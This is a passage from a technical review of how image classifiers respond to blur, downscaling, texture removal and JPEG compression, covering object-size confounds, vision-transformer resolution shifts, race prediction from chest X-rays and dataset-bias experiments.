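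Burgert and colleagues then applied the same operations at increasing strength to ResNet-50s trained for other kinds of image. On natural photographs, shuffling did the most damage and the bilateral filter did very little. On medical images, removing colour did the most damage, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells and hardly at all for retinas and skin lesions. On satellite and aerial images, weakening texture caused large losses in all five datasets, perhaps because fields and housing estates are patterns more than objects. Repeating the tests with Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter gave broadly the same results, so the texture findings don't depend on the quirks of one filter.

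Pretraining explains part of the difference between domains. Four of the five natural-photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues started the satellite networks from ImageNet pretraining too, weakening texture or colour did up to 20% less damage. The ranking of domains stayed broadly the same, but any estimate of how much satellite classifiers rely on texture depends on their training.

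### Fine detail and human judgements of similarity

People in these tests coped well without texture, so tolerance of blur may be a sign that a network sees as people do. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* They used a dataset in which people had compared a 64-pixel patch with two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. A network picks the copy whose internal values are closer to those for the original. The score, which is the rate of agreement with people, ranged from 64.3 for an untrained network to a ceiling of 73.9, set by how far people agree with one another.

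More accurate classifiers often scored worse. A ResNet with 200 layers scored 67.6, while a much less accurate one with 6 layers scored 69.1. One possible explanation was that the low scorers depend more on high frequencies. To test this, Kumar and colleagues removed all frequencies outside a square of side r in the Fourier transform, without retraining the networks on filtered pictures. They then plotted normalised accuracy against r and looked at the slope. A steep slope means that the frequencies just added affected the networks' answers.

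Instead, the 6-layer network had the steeper curve between r = 40 and r = 50 (20 to 25 cycles per image width), so it depended more on fine detail even though it matched human judgements better. Stopping the training of the 200-layer network early also raised both its dependence on high frequencies and its agreement with people. The comparison covers only a few ResNets, and the square filter's sharp cutoff adds ripples, so Kumar and colleagues claim only that networks with low scores are "not necessarily" more reliant on high frequencies. Even this limited claim rules out inferring human-like perception from a degradation curve.

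## How changing resolution also changes object size

Shrinking test images and giving them to the network at their new size removes fine detail, but it also makes the objects smaller. Reducing a 224-pixel photograph to 64 pixels removes detail above 32 cycles per image width, makes a 140-pixel cat 40 pixels long, and shrinks the maps of intermediate values inside the network. If accuracy collapses, that doesn't show that the network relied on the lost detail, because a network trained on large cats may fail on small ones even if it never used that detail.

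Convolutional networks have no built-in way to recognise an object at a different size. They slide small filters across the image, so moving a cat to the left moves the filters' responses to the left, but shrinking the cat produces different responses. The network has to learn each size from examples, so its accuracy depends on how large objects were in the training images.

### Random crops enlarge objects in training

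*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) showed that the standard ImageNet procedure makes objects appear larger in training than at test time. During training, the software crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. At test time, it shrinks the whole photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels and crops the central 224 × 224. Because this central crop isn't resized, it lacks the magnification that the random crops produce in training.

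To work out the difference, take a square photograph W pixels wide with an object r pixels across. Suppose the training crop is also square and covers a fraction σ² of the area, so that it is σW pixels wide. Resizing it to K_train pixels makes the object

r_train = r · K_train / (σW)

pixels across. At test time, the software shrinks the photograph to K_image pixels before the central cut, which gives

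r_test = r · K_image / W.

Dividing one by the other removes both r and W:

r_test / r_train = σ · K_image / K_train.

For example, a 300-pixel cat in a 500-pixel photograph is 154 pixels long at test time. A training crop that covers half the area has σ = 0.71 and makes the same cat 190 pixels long, so the ratio of test size to training size is 0.81.

The software draws the area σ² uniformly between a minimum σ₋² and a maximum σ₊². The average of σ is then

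E[σ] = ⅔ · (σ₊³ − σ₋³) / (σ₊² − σ₋²).

With σ₋² = 0.08 and σ₊ = 1, the expected value of σ is 0.708. Multiplying it by 256/224 gives an expected ratio of test size to training size of 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues round to 0.80. On average, objects appear about a fifth smaller at test time than in training. Objects in the smallest training crops appear at about a third of their training size at test time.

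If this mismatch reduces accuracy, larger test images should help, and the best size should be around 224/0.81 = 277 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on a range of sizes, enlarging the intermediate image in proportion. The size ratios below are calculated from the formula, and the last column gives accuracy after partial retraining, which is described later.

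| Test size (pixels) | Expected object size, test / training | Final internal map | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.23 | 2 × 2 | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 0.46 | 4 × 4 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 | 0.81 | 7 × 7 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 1.04 | 9 × 9 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 1.39 | 12 × 12 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 1.62 | 14 × 14 | 76.6% | 78.4% |

Without fine-tuning, accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects are closest to their training size. The extra detail in a 288-pixel image could also raise accuracy above its level at 224 pixels, but accuracy falls at 384 and 448 pixels, where images hold at least as much detail. Touvron and colleagues also trained a control network on crops of a fixed size, which removes the random zoom. It scored 74.6% at 224 pixels, peaked at 75.2% at 256 and fell to 71.7% at 384. The gain from larger test images shrank from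 1.4 points to 0.6, so the random zoom explains most of the original gain, and extra detail may explain the rest.

The ratio of 0.81 depends on the crop settings, which vary between studies. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) compares the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of the random crop at several minimum areas. With TensorFlow's version, networks trained for 300 passes through the data did best with a minimum of 5% (79.75% accuracy), while networks trained for 30 passes did best with a minimum of 25% (69.15%), the largest tested. If every area is equally likely, as in the formula above, a minimum of 25% gives an expected size ratio of 0.89. Two networks with the same name, both trained at 224 pixels, can therefore have learned from objects of different sizes.

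### Smaller images change the network's internal maps

A ResNet-50 shrinks the width and height of its input by a factor of 32. A 224 × 224 image becomes 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 values, one map per learned feature, while a 64 × 64 image becomes 2,048 maps of only 2 × 2 values. The network then averages each map into a single number and passes the 2,048 averages to a final layer, which chooses the label.

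At 64 pixels, the network averages 4 values per map instead of the 49 it averages at 224 pixels. The network has already set all negative values to zero, so an average is zero only if every value in the map is zero. If each value independently had a 50% chance of being zero, this would happen in 1 out of 16 maps of 4 values and practically never in maps of 49. In the ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues measured, the share of zero averages rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, and the share of averages above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer had learned its weights from the 224-pixel averages, so its inputs at 64 pixels were distributed differently from those it was trained on.

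To correct for this, they fine-tuned only the final layer and the last batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using averages collected in training. They did this at the new size, using the original training photographs cropped like test images. Accuracy at 64 pixels rose from 29.4% to 41.7%, and the best test size moved from 288 to 384 pixels. A simpler correction, which matched only the overall distribution of the averages, brought no gain.

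The fine-tuned network recovered 12 points on the same 64-pixel images, so missing detail did not make those errors unavoidable. Fine-tuning may have corrected for the small maps or taught the final layer to favour features that survive shrinking. A separate ResNet-50 trained at 64 pixels reached 63.2% on 64-pixel images, so they contain enough information for that score, but the 224-pixel network may still have relied on detail that the other network learned to do without.

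Touvron and colleagues also report that a ResNet-50 trained on 128-pixel images, then fine-tuned and tested at 224 pixels, reached 77.1% accuracy, slightly above the 77.0% of the network trained at 224. Because the test images were 224 pixels, this result doesn't show that 128-pixel detail is sufficient. Without fine-tuning, the 128-pixel network scored 75.7% on 224-pixel images and 73.3% on 128-pixel images. Its training images also often showed finer detail than a 128-pixel version of the whole photograph would. A crop covering a quarter of the photograph's area, resized to 128 pixels, shows its part of the scene as finely as a 256-pixel version of the whole photograph.

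Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, found further evidence that object size matters. They trained one ResNet-18 on 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of the same photographs, with separate batch normalisation for each size to account for the shift in activations. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher at 224 pixels and 0.8 points lower at 96 than that of networks trained at one size. The mismatch in object size between training and test images predicts both changes. Adding 96-pixel images makes the average training object smaller and closer in size to objects in 224-pixel tests, while adding 224-pixel images makes it larger and further in size from objects in 96-pixel tests. More varied training data could also explain the gain at 224 pixels, but it would not explain the loss at 96.

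Wang and colleagues also counted images that a network classified correctly only at the lower resolution. With a separate ResNet-18 for each size, 5.2% of the validation images were right at 96 pixels and wrong at 192. Part of this is chance, because two training runs always disagree on some images, but the figure was still 3.8% for a single network trained on five sizes. A small change in accuracy between sizes can therefore hide a larger number of images that switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

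The curve also has kinks unrelated to the photographs. When Touvron and colleagues increased the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy jumped up and down, dropping at multiples of 32, where the final feature map changes size. For this reason, they used only multiples of 32 in their other experiments.

When images are very small, the network may have to change too. *SCREENet* (2020), a study of mammogram classification, reports an average AUC of 0.906 at full resolution, 0.868 at half and 0.817 after stronger downsampling. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) At still lower resolutions, some internal maps became smaller than the filters applied to them, and the researchers skipped the remaining layers, so comparisons with those resolutions are between different networks. The three AUC values also need checking, because the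 study reports the same three averages for training on 100%, 50% and 25% of the data, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Enlarging images without adding detail

*Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) found that accuracy rose roughly linearly as the input grew from 96 to 224 pixels, and attributed this partly to the additional information in larger images. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra detail is the whole explanation. They trained each network separately on 224-pixel images, on images shrunk to 32 pixels, and on images shrunk to 32 pixels and then enlarged to 224. The last two kinds contain the same detail. The table gives each network's ImageNet accuracy as a share of its accuracy with the 224-pixel originals.

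| Network | Shrunk to 32 | Shrunk to 32, enlarged to 224 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19% | 64% |

Removing fine detail while holding the input grid at 224 pixels reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy by 28%. The drop from the original to the 32-pixel images is 72%, but that comparison also changes object size, so the whole drop can't be attributed to lost detail.

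Richter and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them can't add detail. Accuracy was 84.6% at 32 pixels, 92.8% at 224 and 86.8% at 1,024. The best size therefore depends on the network as well as the pictures.

Enlarging a picture increases the size of both the object and the input grid. To separate these effects, Richter and colleagues placed 32-pixel pictures at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer to see where in the network accuracy stopped improving. On plain 32-pixel pictures, the last third of the ResNet-18 added almost nothing to accuracy. The pattern was very similar for the canvas pictures but different for pictures enlarged to fill the 160 pixels. This suggests that object size is the cause, although the evidence concerns which layers improve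 accuracy rather than the network's final accuracy.

The reason probably lies in the network's early layers. As *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (2017) points out, ImageNet networks typically halve the picture's width and height twice in their first two steps, which can erase most of the signal from a small object. A cat 20 pixels long is then only about 5 positions long when it reaches the rest of the network. The paper recommends enlarging small objects and using a network trained at high resolution, rather than building a special network for small images.

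Changing the network can also improve accuracy on small pictures. In the standard ResNet-18, each value in the last layer can be influenced by an area of the picture 413 pixels wide, far wider than a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture. A variant that downsamples less in its early layers reduces this to 109 pixels. It reached 91.95% accuracy on the 32-pixel pictures, almost as high as the standard network reached on enlarged ones. The small pictures therefore contained enough detail for about 92% accuracy, but the standard design made poor use of it.

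### Separating lost detail from smaller objects

A researcher who wants to test detail should shrink the picture and enlarge it again to the original grid. Padding the shrunken picture with a plain border restores the grid but not the size of the object. For a 224-pixel photograph with a 140-pixel cat, the options are:

| Treatment | Detail lost | Cat's length | Input grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 64 | Above 32 cycles per image width | 40 pixels | 64 |
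| Shrink to 64, pad to 224 | Above 32 cycles per image width | 40 pixels | 224 |
| Shrink to 64, enlarge to 224 | Above 32 cycles per image width | 140 pixels | 224 |
| Enlarge to 448 | None | 280 pixels | 448 |

Suppose a frozen network scores 77% on the originals, 60% on the enlarged version, 45% on the padded one and 30% on the plain 64-pixel images. Lost detail then accounts for a drop of 17 points, smaller objects for 15 more and the smaller grid for the last 15. This separation is only approximate, because interpolation adds artifacts to the enlarged images, and padding adds a hard edge and fills most of the network's feature maps with an empty border.

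The choice between blurring and shrinking can reverse a comparison between networks. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, re-examined a claim by Vogelsang and colleagues that newborns' blurry vision helps them learn to recognise faces. The evidence came from two networks trained on 100-pixel photographs of faces. One trained first on faces blurred with σ = 4 and then on sharp ones, while the other trained only on sharp faces. The blurred-first network did better overall across test blurs from σ = 0 to σ = 4, and Katzhendler and Weinshall reproduced this result.

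They objected that the test blurs were meant to represent faces seen from a distance, which look smaller as well as less detailed. So they shrank the test faces to roughly match the detail left by each blur, down to 12% of the original width, and centred them on a 100-pixel grid padded with zeros. The network trained only on sharp faces now did better at every size.

Katzhendler and Weinshall don't isolate the cause of the reversal, but a likely one is the change in spatial frequency. A pattern with 4 cycles across a face has 0.04 cycles per pixel when the face is 100 pixels wide, and 0.33 when it is 12 pixels wide. Shrinking an image therefore makes the slowly varying patterns that survive blurring vary quickly from pixel to pixel. The blurred-first network had trained without quickly varying patterns for half its training. The smallest faces were also narrower than the network's first filters,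 which were 22 pixels wide.

### Vision transformers at new resolutions

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which respond differently to a change of resolution. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patches, and an 896 × 896 picture gives 3,136. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The network also needs a position encoding to represent where each patch is in the picture. The original method adds a learned list of numbers to each token for its place on the grid, so a new grid size requires interpolating between those lists.

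Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, tested eleven public vision transformers with up to 16 times as many patches as they were trained on, enlarging the images in two ways. "Enlarged crops" start from the normal 224-pixel test image and add pixels but no detail, while "resized originals" start from the source photograph and keep whatever detail it has. Object size and the number of patches are the same in both, so any difference in results comes from detail, apart from traces of interpolation.

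For DeiT-S, a small transformer, accuracy fell from 79.9% at 224 pixels to 31.3% on crops enlarged to 896 pixels. Enlarging the crops removed no detail, so the entire loss came from changing the resolution. Accuracy was 41.2% on originals resized to 896 pixels, so the extra detail added about 10 points. Another small transformer, AugReg ViT-S, scored 81.4% at 224 pixels. At 320 pixels, it scored slightly higher on resized originals (81.7%) but lower on enlarged crops (80.6%). Larger objects alone did not help this model, so the object-size explanation for the ResNet-50's peak does not apply to it unchanged.

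Part of the accuracy loss occurs because enlarging an image spreads attention over more patches. Suppose one patch receives half the attention at 224 pixels and 196 others share the rest equally. At 896 pixels there are 3,136 others, and if the scores stay the same, the first patch's share falls to about 6%. Bruce counteracted this by multiplying all attention scores by ln N / ln N_train, where N is the number of tokens and N_train is the number during training. At 896 pixels the factor is ln 3,137 / ln 197 = 1.52. Without retraining, this raised DeiT-S's accuracy on enlarged crops from 31.3% to 53.2%, but across the eleven models it recovered a median of only 23% of the lost accuracy.

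The larger number of patches does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Bruce copied each patch token 16 times inside seven of the public models, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 6.1 points, much less than DeiT-S lost when the pictures were enlarged. In a real enlargement, a 16-pixel patch covers a sixteenth as much of the picture as before, so it may show part of an ear where it used to show the whole ear. Position encodings also have to cover a larger grid. Bruce does not explain why rescaling the scores helps beyond reducing the spread of attention.

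The choice of position encoding makes a large difference at moderate image sizes. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared two families of transformers trained at 224 pixels. DeiT-III uses only a learned embedding for each grid position, and its accuracy fell quickly as the images grew. ViT-5 also uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between patches, and its accuracy didn't drop noticeably from 224 to 512 pixels. The two families differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. Rotary encoding also doesn't guarantee high accuracy at larger sizes. A rotary model had the lowest score, 24.3%, among Bruce's eleven models on enlarged crops at 896 pixels.

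Other work also suggests that the position encoding matters. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) tested transformers between 144 and 512 pixels. A version that replaced the usual position encoding with a fixed weighting of nearby patches was slightly worse at 224 pixels but better at higher resolutions. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) reports that its own method leads other encodings by at least 10.5 points at 1,024 pixels.

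Developers can also train models on many image sizes from the start. *Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) lists NaViT, DINOv2 and RADIOv2.5 as image models trained at several resolutions, and Qwen2-VL as one of the models that answer questions about images at their native size. *What DINO saw* (2026) found that the models it trained needed several scales in training to keep an animal's head distinct from its body across input sizes. The evidence for this finding is pictures of the models' internal features rather than accuracy scores.

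Shrinking a picture changes more than its detail, even for a model that variable-resolution training has made more familiar with small inputs. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two image encoders. One accepts only 448-pixel inputs, so it cuts larger pictures into 448-pixel tiles and processes each separately. The other accepts any size and produces more tokens for larger pictures. Shrinking a square picture from 1,344 to 448 pixels per side would reduce the first encoder's input from nine tiles to one, and the second would produce about a ninth as many tokens. Enlarging the shrunken picture back to 1,344 pixels would restore the original number of tiles and tokens.

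### Resizing and decoding software

The result also depends on which library does the resizing. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared several widely used ones. Pillow, JAX and PyTorch (with its antialiasing option on) average over a wider area the more they shrink a picture, and scikit-image applies a Gaussian blur before shrinking it. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos methods use the same small neighbourhood at any reduction, so strong bicubic reductions in OpenCV contain more aliasing than the same reductions in Pillow. OpenCV's "area" method does average over the whole area each new pixel covers.

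*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* found that an ImageNet network's outputs changed with the resizing method, but it did not measure accuracy or claim that classifiers are unusually fragile to such changes. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that accuracy drops when a network trained with one image decoder is given images decoded by another. *RobustMQ* (2023) explains that the same JPEG file can yield different pixels because libraries implement the inverse cosine transform differently. *SysNoise* also identifies resizing methods and colour conversion as sources of mismatch, the latter because some hardware decoders do not output the RGB values that most networks train on.

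In a degradation test, this becomes a problem if the original and degraded pictures go through different software. For example, the originals may pass through Pillow while a script shrinks and enlarges the test copies with OpenCV. The first point on the curve then reflects both the change of software and the loss of detail. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) avoids this in a benchmark with three decoders and six resizing methods by varying one while keeping the other fixed. It stores the results as arrays of pixel values so that no other program has to decode them.

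## Retraining classifiers on degraded images

A frozen network may fail on blurred photographs only because it has never seen any. To rule this out, researchers train a new network on images degraded in the same way as the test images and measure how accurate it can still become. Each strength of blur needs its own network, so a curve with ten points takes ten training runs.

The drawback is that retraining measures availability, not what the original network relied on.

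Suppose a network must distinguish ceramic mugs from paper cups, with equal numbers of each. Every paper cup has a visible grain, and nine mugs in ten have a visible handle. A network trained on sharp photographs learns to use the grain and scores 99%. Blur removes the grain, and the same network's score falls to 50%. A new network trained on the blurred photographs learns to use the handles and scores 95%, missing only the mugs whose handles are hidden. Judging by the retraining result alone, fine detail seems to add 4 percentage points of accuracy, although the first network relied on nothing else. The new network would also score 95% if the first had relied on handles, so its score doesn't show which feature the first network used.

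The 4 points measure what the grain adds when a network can already see the handles, not how well a network could do with the grain alone. The 95% is also a lower limit on the accuracy possible with the blurred pictures, because a different design or a better training method might raise it.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays. A ResNet-34 trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, reached AUCs of about 0.98 on new images from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from two other collections.

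The researchers then degraded the MIMIC-CXR images to find out where the signal was. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) explain that they retrained the networks for some of these tests but not for others.

| Change to the X-rays | Fresh network for each version? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resized to 160 × 160 or more | Yes | Above 0.95 |
| Resized to 32 × 32 | Yes | 0.78 to 0.79 |
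| Resized to 4 × 4 | Yes | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Low-pass filter | Yes | High until the diameter falls to about 10 |
| High-pass filter | Yes | High up to a diameter of 100 |
| Gaussian blur | No, test images only | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Added noise | No, test images only | 0.74 to 0.80 |

In a 4 × 4 image, each pixel averages a sixteenth of the picture, so no rib or lung edge is visible. The AUC of 0.63 to 0.66 for predicting race from these images is above chance, but it is close to the 0.64 to 0.65 that Gichoya and colleagues got on another collection using only age, sex, disease and body build. The sixteen grey values may therefore contain little information beyond a patient's general build. The AUCs for small images may also be too low, because shrinking an X-ray not only removes detail but also shrinks the chest and the network's feature maps.

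The low-pass filter keeps the Fourier frequencies inside a circle of diameter d around zero frequency, and the high-pass filter keeps those outside it. The DenseNet-121 networks in these tests take images 224 pixels wide. If the filters act on images of that size, a diameter of 10 puts the cutoff at 5 cycles per image width, and a diameter of 100 puts it at 50. Banerjee and colleagues call the same number a radius in one caption, which would double both cutoffs. When the high-pass filter removed everything below the higher cutoff, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

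Banerjee and colleagues also trained networks on single bands of frequencies. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from the rest was 0.86 with only diameters 10 to 25, 0.87 with 50 to 75, 0.84 with 100 to 125 and 0.75 with 125 to 150. When they instead removed everything from 10 to 150, the AUC was still 0.82.

The low-pass networks did much better than chance, so the signal can't be only in fine detail, such as sensor noise or the texture of bone. A low-pass filter would have removed such a signal, and a network trained on the filtered images would have performed at chance. By the same reasoning, the high-pass results rule out a signal that exists only at low frequencies.

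These results don't identify which features the networks use. A sharp edge has energy at every frequency, so a single anatomical outline could provide a signal in every band. A high-pass image also keeps thin outlines that trace the shape of the chest, so even a network that receives only high frequencies may be using shape. (Such an image is nearly flat grey, but a network can amplify variations too faint for a person to see.) A difference in exposure could also provide a signal in every band, because it changes contrast at all frequencies. The networks were trained separately, so each may rely on different features, perhaps body shape in the coarsest band, rib edges in the middle and differences between scanners in the finest.

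Tests of which part of the image the networks relied on were no more conclusive. Newly trained networks did almost as well with any one of nine squares blacked out, and most squares were nearly sufficient alone. Networks did worst when given only the bottom middle square, with an AUC of 0.60. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features responsible, and they conclude that developers probably can't remove racial information by filtering or shrinking the images.

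The results for blur and noise are a different kind of evidence, because the network had trained only on clean images. Its AUC on clean images was 0.93 to 0.94, and blur removed most of its margin above chance, while networks trained on low-pass images did well until the filtering was severe. This resembles the result for mugs and cups, although the blur and the filters may not have been equally strong. The exact figures are also uncertain. The supplement to *Reading Race* lists 0.59 to 0.64 for blur and 0.64 to 0.72 for noise, but the main text of both versions of the study gives 0.64 to 0.72 for blur, possibly because someone misread a row.

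Banerjee and colleagues came closer to testing reliance with a network they had trained to detect disease. They froze it, replaced its final layer and trained only the new layer to predict race, which gave AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. The values the network computes for diagnosis therefore carry information about race, but its original final layer may not have used it. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless write that AI models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. They base this on earlier reports that such models perform unequally across groups. Their own filtering and resizing tests can't show this, because the networks in those tests were trained only to predict race.

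### Telling photograph collections apart

Retraining is better for checking whether a suspected trace is the only signal in a dataset. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a convolutional network to identify which of three large collections a photograph came from: YFCC (from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC or DataComp (both from the wider web). They used a million training images from each. The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

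An obvious explanation is that the collections used different JPEG quality factors or stored colours differently. To test this, Liu and He degraded all the training and test images and trained a new network for each degradation. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remained.

| Change to all images | Accuracy | Share of margin above chance |
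|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 1.00 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 3 | 80.9% | 0.93 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 5 | 78.1% | 0.87 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 77.3% | 0.86 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 75.1% | 0.81 |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 | 78.4% | 0.88 |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 | 68.4% | 0.68 |

Liu and He conclude that low-level traces are not the main reason a network can tell the collections apart. Their results show that a network can do this without most of the fine detail. But the network that scored 84.7% may still have used compression traces, just as the first network used the grain of the cups. Recompressing the test images for the 84.7% network would check this more directly.

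Blurring and shrinking also preserve some low-level differences, such as overall colour and brightness. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced every image with its average colour. A network trained on these plain rectangles still reached 48.5% accuracy, mainly because the YFCC photographs are darker. They could be darker because of what people photograph or how the files were processed.

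Zeng and colleagues used a shorter training run, which gave 82.0% accuracy on unaltered images. They then split greyscale versions of the images at a radius of 40 in the Fourier transform and trained one network on each half. The low-pass network reached 70.4% and the high-pass network 79.2%. Their margins above chance, 37 and 46 points, add up to 83 points, far more than the 49-point margin on the full images, so the two halves must share much of the same information. This is another reason a small loss after retraining is weak evidence that the original network did not rely on the removed detail.

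A high-pass filter keeps the outlines of objects as well as compression traces, so the high-pass result doesn't show which of the two the classifier used. Using drawings that contained only object outlines, made by a separate network, a classifier reached 73.2% accuracy. The best evidence against a purely technical explanation comes from captions. Zeng and colleagues had an AI model describe each photograph in one sentence, then trained a language model that identified the collection from that sentence alone 63.8% of the time. Captions contain no block edges or sensor noise, so the collections must differ in what their pictures show.

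### Which chest X-ray findings need detail

For most medical images, the practical question is how far a hospital or developer can shrink them. For *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), Wollek, Hyska and colleagues trained a separate DenseNet-121 at each of five resolutions on ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Only some findings are marked with boxes. For those, the second column gives the side length of a square with the same area as the average box, in pixels of the 1,024-pixel image.

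| Finding | Typical size | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule (small spot) | 74 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| Emphysema | – | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.937 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | – | 0.748 | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.850 |
| Pleural thickening | – | 0.730 | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.796 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 235 | 0.799 | 0.839 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.877 |
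| Mass | 224 | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.829 |
| Effusion (fluid) | 249 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Pneumonia | 399 | 0.688 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 429 | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.775 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Nodules gain most from resolution above 256 pixels. An average nodule is only about 5 pixels wide in a 64-pixel image and 19 in a 256-pixel one. An enlarged heart is 27 pixels wide even at 64, and the AUC for detecting it barely changes above 128. Factors other than size also matter. A pneumothorax covers a slightly larger area than a mass but gains more from resolution, probably because its visible sign is often the thin line at the edge of the lung. Emphysema and fibrosis can affect wide areas of the lung, yet they also gain, perhaps because they change its texture.

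Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The AUC fell for seven of the 14 findings when image size rose from 256 to 512 pixels, although the larger images contain at least as much information. The cause must be chance variation between training runs or a design poorly suited to the larger size, and either could produce similar differences elsewhere in the table. Sabottke and Spieler (2020), cited by Wollek and colleagues, found the best results between 256 and 448 pixels.

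Changing the resolution of the X-rays changes the size of the network's internal maps as well as the amount of detail. DenseNet-121 shrinks its input 32-fold along each side, so its last maps are 2 × 2 at 64 pixels and 32 × 32 at 1,024. Richter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed that enlarging pictures can improve accuracy even when it adds no detail. A researcher could separate the two effects by shrinking the X-rays to 64 pixels, enlarging them to 1,024 and training on those.

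Wollek and colleagues argue that low resolution forces a network to use spurious features. At 256 pixels, the network still detects nodules with an AUC of 0.761, but the boxes they drew around the bright regions of its heatmaps never overlapped the marked nodules by the required 10% (the shared area divided by the combined area). At 128 pixels and below, this test was close to impossible to pass. Each cell of a 4 × 4 heatmap covers 256 × 256 pixels of the full-size X-ray, and an average nodule fills only 8% of that, so a heatmap that lit up exactly the right cell would still fail for an average nodule. The 256-pixel result is stronger evidence, since a single cell there could pass, but it is based on only 18 nodules. The networks may well have used other signs that accompany nodules, but the heatmaps are weak evidence that they did.

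A second dataset suggests that X-rays keep much of their diagnostic information even at 28 pixels. In *Low-Resolution Chest X-ray Classification via Knowledge Distillation and Multi-Task Learning*, Akhter, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on 15,000 X-rays at four resolutions. For their largest network, the AUC for individual findings was 0.860 at 224 pixels, 0.872 at 112, 0.826 at 56 and 0.794 at 28. For the simpler task of telling normal from abnormal X-rays, it fell from 0.906 to 0.827. The transformers take 224-pixel inputs, so the smaller X-rays were probably enlarged first, which would keep the size of the heart and the input grid constant.

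Akhter and colleagues then trained the 28-pixel network to imitate the outputs and internal values of a network that saw the same X-rays at 224 pixels. Its AUC rose from 0.794 to 0.839 for individual findings and from 0.827 to 0.877 for distinguishing normal from abnormal X-rays. The 28-pixel test images were unchanged, so ordinary retraining had not used all the information in them, and its results give only a lower limit on how much is available.

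### Compressing the training images

JPEG files can shrink a long way before a retrained classifier loses accuracy, at least when the pictures are large. At Amazon, Nayak and Friedland, in *Deep Layers Beware*, compressed six datasets to ten different levels and fine-tuned a separate pretrained network on each version. Four of the datasets lost almost nothing until a setting of 0.3, where a small network, EfficientNet-B0, gave these results:

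| Dataset | File size after compression | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 22% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 14% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 33% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 22% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34% | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 83% | 64% |

The 0.3 setting probably corresponds to a JPEG quality factor of 30, since Nayak and Friedland label uncompressed input as 100 in one place. It isn't the ratio of the file sizes. Even texture recognition still worked at this setting. The networks work on shrunken versions of the photographs, and shrinking a photograph discards many of the patterns that JPEG rounds most coarsely.

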